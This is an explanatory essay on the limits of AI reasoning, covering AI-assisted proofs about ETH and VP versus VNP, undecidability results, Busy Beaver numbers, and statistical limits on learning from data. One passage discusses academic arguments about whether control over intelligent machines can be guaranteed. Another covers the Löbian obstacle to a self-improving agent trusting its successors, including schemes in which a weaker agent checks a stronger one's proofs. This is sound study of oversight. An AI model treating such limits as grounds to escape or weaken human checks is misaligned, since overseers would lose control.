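A proof can pass the check even if the formal statement doesn't mean what its authors intended, so people still have to read the statement and its definitions. The checker can also have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that seemed to refute the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Kumar then discovered that the same method could make Lean accept any false statement. The developers fixed the fault on 28 July, as IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports.

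Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted ETH in public, are organising an independent review. Williams criticised OpenAI for choosing the people who would oversee the assessment and told reporters that academics should have chosen them. The organisers planned open working groups, a full account that people can read, and an online conference before the end of 2026. On 19 November UC San Diego said the review was continuing, and Eurasia Review notes that taking part in the review's public forum does not certify the proofs.

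A third refutation makes the result easier for people to assess. In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas are their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them.

| Claim | Machine check | Expert review as of late November 2026 |
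|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's refutation of ETH | Lean, for a slightly weaker bound | In progress |
| Anthropic's refutation of ETH | Lean | In progress |
| Mazor and Pass's refutation of ETH | None reported | Newly posted |

Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers only to preprints that claim to refute it. Three separate proofs, two of them with machine checks, make it very likely that the hypothesis is false, although the review has not reported a verdict.

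### When the new algorithm would be faster

None of this makes large 3-SAT problems easier to solve in practice. According to Anthropic's paper, its bound in terms of clauses beats trying every assignment only above about 2^8,000 clauses. Majdoddin found that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, the algorithm becomes faster than the best earlier ones only at about 2^33,858 clauses. Improvements to the algorithm reduce that to about 2^420, or 10^126, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write such a formula down. For 3-SAT in general, the improvements lower the estimated crossover from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10^9).

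Majdoddin's paper is an unreviewed preprint written with the help of Claude models, but V. Tulsyan separately calculated the same figure, 2^33,858, for the original algorithm. GeekWeek reported a crossover of only 10 million variables, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Stefan Szeider, whom Majdoddin cites, calculated that OpenAI's main algorithm uses only exhaustive search below about 2^(10^10) variables.

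Better engineering is unlikely to close the gap. Majdoddin argues that no algorithm built on the same grid pattern could beat the earlier ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. A usable algorithm would need a different idea, and it's impossible to say whether one exists. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo told AFP almost nobody would notice immediate consequences.

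### Which barriers fell and which remain

The effect on theory is larger, but not as large as early reports suggested. NDTV, citing *WIRED*, reported that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination. Brunner and colleagues reply that most results based on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form if ETH is replaced with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990.

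They prove that this older conjecture is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't come close to violating it. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would, but it would still need about 2^871,000 steps for a million variables. So even if this second barrier fell, it could make no practical difference.

The older conjecture also implies limits on approximation. Brunner and colleagues show that, if it holds, then for some fixed fraction, no algorithm much faster than exponential can always tell a satisfiable formula from one in which every assignment violates at least that fraction of the clauses. Refuting ETH is therefore not enough to show that approximate answers can always be computed quickly.

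The failure of ETH did remove some barriers, including one for a problem called Cluster Editing. The aim is to make at most k changes to the links in a network so that it splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. ETH implied that the number of steps had to grow exponentially with k, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to turn any faster 3-SAT algorithm into a faster algorithm for this problem.

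The new algorithms don't seem to help with other problems, particularly those whose solution must form a single connected network. The natural way to express connectedness in a formula uses about n log n variables instead of n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* explains that this increase outweighs the small saving from the new algorithms.

### New lower bounds

AI has also produced claims that, if correct, would establish barriers. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that the classes VP and VNP are different. These are algebraic counterparts of P and NP. They concern how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a formula, rather than how many steps it takes to decide a yes-or-no question.

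The usual example compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up every product made by choosing one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Those signs allow a shortcut that takes about n³ steps for a table with n rows. The best general method known for the permanent takes roughly n × 2^n steps. For 20 rows, the determinant takes about 8,000 steps and the permanent about 21 million.

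If the proofs are correct, the number of operations needed to compute the permanent eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Earlier results were far weaker; OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a lower bound of order n⁴/log n, for a more restricted kind of calculation. Both companies again supplied Lean proofs, and Anthropic's passed an external check by three independently written programs, according to Root.cz (2026). This check makes a fault like the one in July much less likely to matter, but Root.cz found no public record of a full check by human experts.

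On 24 November OpenAI claimed an exact limit on matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in neural networks. The ordinary method needs about n³ operations to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns. OpenAI says it has an algorithm that lowers the exponent to 2.25 and a proof that no algorithm can go lower in the arithmetic model it uses. For tables with 10,000 rows, that would reduce 10^12 operations to 10^9, ignoring constant factors. Those factors may matter a great deal, and any practical gain would depend on how well the algorithm runs on real chips.

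The separation of VP and VNP doesn't settle whether P equals NP, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the next day. A program can decide whether a tour below a given length exists without computing a formula that encodes every tour. According to Root.cz, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson nevertheless wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof that P and NP differ might not be far off. Such a proof would confirm what most programmers already assume, that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. It would not make any particular instance harder, so routing software would work as well as before.

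## Questions that no reasoner can settle

Trying every assignment will eventually solve any 3-SAT puzzle, so the only obstacle is time. For some other problems, no method solves every case, even with unlimited time. Logicians proved this in the 1930s, and people have cited their theorems as limits on machine intelligence ever since.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, which of the two will happen. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. The proof is short:

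1. Suppose there is such a program, H. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H always outputs either "halts" or "runs forever", and the output is always correct.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P would halt if its input were its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's output is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever".
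3. Give D its own text as input. If H's output is "halts", D runs forever. If H's output is "runs forever", D halts.
4. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

If a program halts, anyone can confirm it by running the program until it stops. The hard case is a program that is still running after a trillion steps, because it might stop at the next step or never stop.

More exotic hardware is unlikely to settle these questions. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defends the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that no physical process can compute anything an ordinary computer could not, given enough time and memory. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics describes everything physical. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Nobody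 can prove the thesis mathematically, but if true, it applies to brains as well as machines.

### Gödel, Rice and Chaitin

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and can handle basic arithmetic, it cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic. This is his first incompleteness theorem. For a system that proves only true statements, the theorem follows from the halting problem, which no program can solve. If the system could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it doesn't, a computer could solve the halting problem by searching through all possible proofs.

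Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system cannot prove every truth of arithmetic if it includes enough arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms. Mathematicians can add a missing truth as a new axiom, but the larger system has gaps of its own. The second theorem states that no such system can prove its own consistency.

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, covers any property of a program's outputs that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing a certain password. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. In the password example, given any program P, one can write a new program that first runs P and then prints the password. The new program prints the password only if P halts, so a perfect password checker would solve the halting problem.

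According to Fox, Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that guaranteeing control over intelligent machines is impossible in general, because a method for doing so would solve the halting problem. Fox replies that Rice's theorem does not, in general, make it impossible to decide whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. A simpler reply is that Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but a developer needs to check only the program that is about to run, and can write it to be easy to check. Whether anyone can do this for a large neural network is a hard practical question that Rice's theorem doesn't resolve.

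Gregory Chaitin's theorem, from the 1970s, is about the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For every consistent formal system of this kind, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than L bits. Yet nearly all long strings are that complex. For a record of a million coin flips, the chance that a program more than 20 bits shorter could produce it is below one in a million. The theorem rules out proving that a long description is as short as possible, so a scientist could find the simplest theory that fits a large body of data and be unable to prove that no simpler one exists.

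### The Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver function shows how quickly questions about simple programs become difficult. It is defined using Turing machines, very basic computers that move along an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, the machine's current state and the symbol in the current cell determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, counting only machines that start on a blank tape and eventually halt.

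BB(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state Turing machine can take on a blank tape before halting, so a machine still running after BB(n) steps will never stop. Knowing BB(n) would therefore solve the halting problem for every n-state machine on a blank tape. No algorithm can solve that problem for all n, so none can compute BB(n) for every n. A 25-state machine can test Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds a counterexample. Knowing BB(25) would settle the conjecture in principle, though nobody could run a machine for that long.

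The first four values of the Busy Beaver function are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Tibor Radó, who invented the function in 1962, called the fourth value "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963, but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983. In 1989 two researchers found a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this was the record, but an online collaboration did so in 2024. Most of the contributors had no academic affiliation (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). They had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. General-purpose programs decided all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 starts to repeat itself only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps.

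Nobody knows BB(6), but Blanchard and colleagues give a lower bound of 2↑↑↑5. A tower of five twos, 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), is a number with 19,729 digits. The bound is also a tower of twos, but the number of twos in it is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), even the much smaller bound of 2022 had more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

About 1,300 six-state machines remained undecided at the end of October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page maintained by the same community. One of them, Antihydra, does something that takes only a few lines to explain. Start with a = 0 and b = 4, and repeat these rules:

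- If b is even, add 2 to a and replace b with 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is above 0, subtract 1 from a and replace b with 3(b + 1)/2.
- If b is odd and a is 0, halt.

The machine's pair of numbers (a, b) goes from (0, 4) to (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36) and so on. If b were odd or even at random, with equal chance, a would grow by half a unit per round on average, and once a had reached 1,000, the chance of the machine ever halting would be less than 1 in 10^209. It almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved it. John Conway showed in 1972 that no algorithm can settle all questions of a similar kind, though this particular one may still be answerable.

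### A machine that set theory cannot settle

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a formal system strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. One can build a Turing machine that goes through every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF can't prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit machine for which ZF can't prove whether it halts. It had 7,910 states, and others have since found much smaller ones. The record in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* is 215 states, set on 21 October 2026 by Vladimir Reshetnikov, who used Claude to formalise the proof. ZF therefore can't determine BB(215) or any later value, assuming that it proves no false statements about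 which machines halt. It can determine BB(5), so the first value it can't determine is between BB(6) and BB(215). Scott Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF can't determine BB(20), and a reader's comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* quotes his later suggestion that this might happen at 7, 8 or 9 states.

### Legg's limit on prediction

The theorems also apply to learning. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time and predict the next. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed the programs unlimited time, memory and data.

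For every predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each guess. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly n bits or more. AIXI's prediction method avoids this limit only because it is uncomputable.

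Predictors of about that complexity exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced enough symbols, then copies one that matches the data so far. Writing down h takes about n bits, which accounts for most of the predictor's complexity. But no algorithm can compute h for every n, so this proof gives no general way to build the predictor.

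Beyond some value of n, no formal system can even prove that a given predictor works. If one could, a short program could search through all its proofs until it found one showing that some predictor works for n-bit sequences, and output that predictor. The search program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. It would describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which contradicts the earlier result. Legg puts the cut-off at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, for reasonable choices of formal system and computer.

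Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This adds little new restriction on AI, since developers already judge their models by testing them. The sequences that require complex predictors are also very unusual. Legg shows that one simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute once n is large, and nature is unlikely to produce sequences that take longer. However, this simple predictor is far too slow to use. A practical predictor has to be fast, so it will also fail on some sequences that take little computation to generate, such as the output of a good cipher.

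### Trusting an equally strong successor

An AI that designs its own successor needs some reason to trust that successor. If it requires proof, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what it can prove. Let T be a formal system and A a statement. If T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true", then T can also prove A. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove 0 = 1.

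In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem they called the Löbian obstacle. They considered an agent that acts only when it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. The agent wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It can't predict everything the successor will do, only that the successor will prove each action safe before taking it. To conclude that those actions will be safe, the agent needs to know that whatever T proves safe is safe, and T can't prove that in general. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation has to use a weaker system than the last.

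There are several partial solutions:

- **A long descent.** Designers can add an axiom stating that T is reliable, another stating that the enlarged system is reliable, and so on a thousand times. Each successor gives up one axiom, so the agents can approve a thousand generations before they run out.
- **Probability instead of proof.** In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Its current probabilities come to agree with what it expects its later ones to be. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the method is far too slow to use.
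- **Checking each action.** The agent can require the successor to hand over its proof before it acts. Since proofs are usually easier to check than to find, a weaker agent can supervise a stronger one, but it then has to approve every action.

The Löbian obstacle limits how certain a self-improving system can be about its successors, but not how capable those successors can become. A system that accepted good evidence instead of proof could keep improving, at the risk of making a mistake. Current AI systems act without a proof of safety, and companies release new models based on tests.

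### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning follows a formal system F. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F is consistent, it can't prove G, but the mathematician can see that G is true. Her reasoning therefore goes beyond F, and the same argument works for any other system. If Lucas and Penrose are right, machines cannot reach the human level in at least part of mathematics.

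Most logicians and philosophers reject the argument. The mathematician can see only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, which F cannot do, she would have to know that F, a complete description of her own reasoning, is consistent. People are poor judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a set of axioms before Bertrand Russell told him in 1902 that the axioms led to a contradiction.

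C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Other people can assert it consistently, but Lucas would contradict himself if he did. This doesn't make other people more intelligent than Lucas. Similarly, a person may be able to see a truth about a machine that the machine can't prove, and the machine may be able to establish a similar truth about the person.

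Penrose also suggested that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. There is no good evidence for this, and Fox's argument is a reason to doubt it. Even if Penrose were right, engineers might be able to build devices that use the same physics.

### How far the theorems limit a superintelligence

The halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out general methods, but they don't rule out answers to particular questions. For any finite list of yes-or-no questions, there is a program that prints the right answers. Ten questions, for example, have only 1,024 possible lists of answers, and one of them is correct. This doesn't help find the right list, but it shows that undecidability applies only to infinite collections of questions.

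The theorems of Gödel and Chaitin do concern particular statements, but only relative to a particular set of axioms. Nearly all mathematicians believe that ZF is consistent, and so that the 215-state machine never halts, because nobody has found a contradiction in ZF in a century of working with it. A superintelligence that wanted to go beyond its own axioms would also have to rely on evidence and judgement, though its judgement might be much better than theirs.

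RBC-Ukraine's *Межа суперінтелекту*, citing the website Futura, claims that the halting problem refutes the idea of a technological singularity in which machines learn to solve every problem. The halting problem does rule out such machines, but Good and Bostrom define superintelligent machines by comparison with people, who can't solve the halting problem either. None of the proofs refers to human ability, so they can't show how far a machine could surpass it.

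Recent work on six-state machines suggests that more progress is possible on questions that people have left open. The September 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, reports a clear increase in the number of machines solved and attributes much of it to AI. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that found and proved simple rules, similar to Antihydra's, for eleven machines with no previously documented analysis. It did not establish whether any of the eleven halts. Dos Santos and colleagues expect the Busy Beaver problem to keep supplying questions beyond the reach of any given algorithm, however sophisticated AI becomes. But a system could settle all the remaining six-state machines, which no human mathematician has managed, without violating any of these theorems.

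## How much can be learned from limited data

A reasoner can settle mathematical questions by proof, but it needs observations to learn which of the many possible worlds it lives in. Any set of observations contains a limited amount of information. A better mind could learn more from the same data than people do, but only up to limits that statisticians have worked out in some detail.

### Three frames of a falling apple

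In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. Humanity, which in the story has an average IQ of 140, receives about half a megabyte in a month and a half, and then nothing for ten years. In that time, physicists work out that the bits are probably a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

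Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available to him. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though it might not be the leading hypothesis. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, which is more accurate than Newton's.

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined what such frames contain. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points near its edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. After that, each frame adds less, and the 2,001st adds almost nothing.

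It takes at least four video frames to test even whether a falling apple accelerates at a constant rate. If a camera takes 30 frames a second, starting at the moment of release, the apple has fallen 0, 5 and 22 millimetres in the first three. Constant acceleration would fit any three such measurements, because a parabola can be drawn through them. The fourth frame, when the apple has fallen 49 millimetres, is the first that could show that the acceleration isn't constant.

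Under Newton's law, all masses attract one another, but the frames show no sign of this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than 3 × 10^−12 newtons, which would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of that because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. The camera would record two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against attraction. To explain the fall by attraction, a reasoner has to assume an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as an apple. It could more simply assume that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

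General relativity is even further out of reach, because near the Earth's surface its predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion. Astronomers told the two theories apart by a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and by the bending of starlight near the Sun, observed during an eclipse. titotal also asked readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and later revealed that both were computer graphics made by programs that included neither theory.

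The two writers disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, while titotal takes him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely, which the frames can't support. Considering the theory is much easier, because its equations are short and a mind that went through all short theories would come across them. The spaceship might even suggest the theory, since Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell acceleration from gravity. But a list of all short theories is of little use until evidence singles one out.

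Yudkowsky is on firmer ground with his more general point, that a limit on learning need not be close to the human level.

### What each observation can add

The most basic limit, which appears in Yudkowsky's story, is that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. Twenty yes-or-no answers can therefore identify one item out of 2^20, or about a million, but only if each question splits the candidates evenly. Asking "Is it number 7?" has about a one-in-a-million chance of identifying the item immediately, and on average the answer provides only about 0.00002 bits.

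A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels with 24 bits of colour each contains 7.4 million bits, probably far more than are needed to write down the known laws of physics. But most of those bits are redundant, and a bit helps to choose between two theories only if the theories give it different probabilities. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on, which records no more about the world than a cheap one.

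Even relevant measurements bring diminishing returns. In the mid-1940s C. R. Rao and Harald Cramér independently found the smallest error that an estimate can have. Suppose someone makes n independent measurements of a quantity, each with Fisher information I, a measure of how strongly the data depend on that quantity. Under standard conditions, any estimate whose errors average out to zero has

variance ≥ 1 / (nI).

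The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it can fall no faster than 1/√n. If a kitchen scale has a random error of 1 gram, 100 weighings can reduce the error to 0.1 grams, and 10,000 weighings to 0.01 grams. Each tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as much data, however clever the analysis. Using a scale with a tenth of the noise would improve precision as much as taking a hundred times as many weighings.

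The Cramér-Rao bound shows that filming apples is an impractical way to make very precise measurements. If a camera can locate an apple to within a millimetre in one video, reducing the error to a nanometre would take about a trillion videos, even if all other influences averaged out to zero.

Learning a general rule to a given accuracy requires a minimum number of examples, which statisticians call the sample complexity. It depends on how flexible the candidate rules are. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proposed measuring this flexibility by the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way, now called the VC dimension. For example, rules of the form "this part breaks under any load above t" have a VC dimension of 1. Changing t can give a single load either label, but no value of t makes the part break under the lighter of two loads and survive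 the heavier. Straight lines that divide points on a page into two groups have a VC dimension of 3.

If one of the rules is exactly right, the number of random examples needed for an error rate of ε is roughly proportional to d/ε, where d is the VC dimension. To see what a cleverer learner could gain in the breaking load example, suppose the loads are spread evenly over a known range and the learner wants to be 95% sure of an error rate below 1%.

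| Method | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Random loads; set t at the lightest load that broke a part | about 300 |
| Random loads; set t midway between that load and the heaviest one survived | about 150 |
| Choose each load to halve the remaining range | 7 |

Better analysis of the same kind of data halves the number of tests needed, whereas choosing which tests to run eliminates the need for nearly all of them. A superintelligence that could decide what to measure might therefore need far less data than one that had to learn from existing data.

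### Why simple worlds are easier to learn

Large neural networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels, so bounds based on the VC dimension guarantee almost nothing about them. They still learn well from real data because such data have a great deal of structure, whereas the bounds also cover the worst case.

Structure also explains why David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 matters less than it seems. The theorem shows that all learners do equally well on cases they haven't seen, averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to eight of ten yes-or-no questions. The other two have four possible pairs of answers, and if all four are equally likely, any pair of guesses gets one right on average.

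That average gives every labelling equal weight, and nearly all labellings have no pattern. In the real world, apples fall today as they did yesterday, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The theorem shows that a learner can't succeed without some assumptions about the world. It doesn't limit how much better a machine's assumptions could be than a person's.

Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 how little data an ideal learner needs if the world is simple. His predictor, which AIXI also uses, considers every program that could be producing the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Suppose the true program is 1,000 bits long and produces a fixed sequence of 0s and 1s. It starts with a weight of 2^−1000, out of a total of at most 1. The predictor always chooses the symbol with more weight behind it, so each mistake rules out programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight.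 The true program keeps its weight, so the predictor can make at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever.

If the process is partly random, the bound applies to the gap between the predicted probability and the true one. Over all steps, the expected sum of the squared gaps is at most

K × (ln 2) / 2,

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process in bits. For a complexity of 1,000 bits, the sum is at most 347. The predictor will therefore be off by more than ten percentage points on no more than about 35,000 steps on average, out of infinitely many.

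The errors can come late. If a simple rule has an exception at step one million, the predictor will probably get that step wrong. K also has to cover everything that affects the data, which for a webcam includes the camera, the light and the apple tree as well as the law of gravity. And like AIXI, the predictor is uncomputable. Still, the bound shows that a shortage of data need not be a serious obstacle to learning simple laws, provided the data depend on those laws strongly enough to reveal them.

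### What no reasoning can recover

Solomonoff's predictor still guesses the toss of a fair coin wrong half the time. It soon learns that the probability of heads is 50%, and past tosses contain no other information about the next one. According to standard quantum mechanics, some events are unpredictable in principle. For example, nothing about a radioactive atom determines when it will decay, so even a perfect reasoner could only give the odds.

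Information can also disappear before anyone analyses it. If a camera blurs two different number plates into the same pixels, no analysis of the photo can show which car it was. Software that sharpens the image only produces a plausible guess. The general rule, known as the data-processing inequality, is that processing a signal can't increase the information it contains about its source. A superintelligence would need other evidence, such as a toll record, to identify the car.

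Causes can remain hidden even when the data are perfect and unlimited. Suppose a survey of 100 adults gives these results:

| | Exercise | Don't exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40 | 10 |
| Unhealthy | 10 | 40 |

One explanation is that exercise makes people healthy. Half of all adults exercise, for reasons unrelated to their health, and exercise raises their chance of being healthy from 20% to 80%. Another is that health makes people exercise. Half of all adults are healthy, for reasons unrelated to exercise, and good health raises their chance of exercising from 20% to 80%. Both models produce the same table of proportions, so surveying a million people would only confirm those proportions, without showing which model is right.

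An experiment can separate them. Researchers choose at random who exercises and who doesn't, so health can no longer affect the choice.

| Share of people who end up healthy | If exercise causes health | If health causes exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to exercise | 80% | 50% |
| Assigned not to exercise | 20% | 50% |

A trial with only 20 people in each group would usually settle the question, although a survey of the whole world could not.

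Observation can sometimes reveal causes. Records over time may show whether people started exercising before or after their health improved. With three or more variables, patterns of correlation can also help. Rain and the use of a garden sprinkler may be unrelated in general, but if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler has probably been on. Under standard assumptions, a link that appears only once the state of the lawn is known suggests that rain and the sprinkler both make the lawn wet. A better mind would notice more clues like this in existing data, and so need fewer experiments.

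Even if a trillion videos showed two apples drifting together, the cause might be the air rather than gravity, because placing them side by side can change the airflow in a way that pushes them together. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in 1798 with a sensitive balance, lead balls of about 160 kg and an enclosure that kept out draughts. titotal thinks an AI with the same information could discover the laws of physics much faster than people did, but that it would still need the experiments.

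### How close language models are to the limit on prediction

The limit that noise sets is easiest to study in language models. A model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A common formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results of many models. Increasing N and D shrinks the last two terms but leaves E, the irreducible loss, unchanged. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains, E is the loss that an ideal predictor would have with the same context.

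*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimated E at 0.317 nats per byte on web text from August 2026. A nat is 1.44 bits, and a byte is about one character of English. The best model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334, so better models could reduce the loss by only about 5%. But the difference accumulates with each character, so over a typical 1,000-character passage, the ideal predictor would give the actual text a probability about 14 million times higher than DeepSeek's model does.

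These estimates of the floor are uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a range of 0.260 to 0.334, which implies that between 0% and 22% of the best model's loss is removable. Their fit allowed values up to 0.352, but they capped the range at that model's loss because the floor can't be higher than a loss already achieved. The choice of formula can matter even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code and got a large irreducible loss from one and almost none from the other.

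The floor also falls as the predictor sees more of the text. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English passages, and he thought the unpredictability of the text levelled off after about 100 characters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the unpredictability of web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters, although that of poetry did seem to level off. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave their models at most 1,024 tokens, or a few thousand characters, so a model that can read a whole book has a lower floor than the one they estimated.

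A model that reached the floor might be more capable than the people who wrote the text. For example, predicting a scientific paper's results from its methods as accurately as possible might require understanding the subject better than the scientists, who had to run the experiment to find out. Whether training on human text can produce such understanding is a separate question.

### Data efficiency compared with children

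Language models need far more text than people do. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) estimates that children hear 10 million to 100 million words in early development, while many current models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. That is ten thousand to a million times as many.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats such comparisons as rough illustrations, because web text is unlike speech to children, and children also see, touch and interact with the world. Children start with a brain shaped by evolution. But a large model learns far more facts than any child, often in dozens of languages, so it needs part of the extra text for this extra knowledge.

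Training models on what children hear makes the comparison fairer. *Baby Scale* (2026) did this with transcripts of videos recorded by children aged 6 to 36 months. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved less than those of models trained on synthetic text. Children may learn much of what they know about meaning and the world from what they see and do, which transcripts leave out.

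Children also seem to become more efficient as they learn. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" from a single trip to the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In the paper's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power. If every hour of listening counted equally, the exponent would be 1, but the estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. When a child gets 10% older, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 to 3.6, rather than 1.1.

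For small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was close to 1. This is good evidence that children and those models differ, but not of why. The data on children are parents' reports of what their children say, so the acceleration may partly reflect maturing brains or improving speech. The models used the 2019 GPT-2 design. Larger models can learn a new word from a few examples in a prompt, but Frank notes that they typically gain this ability only after training on far more data than a child receives.

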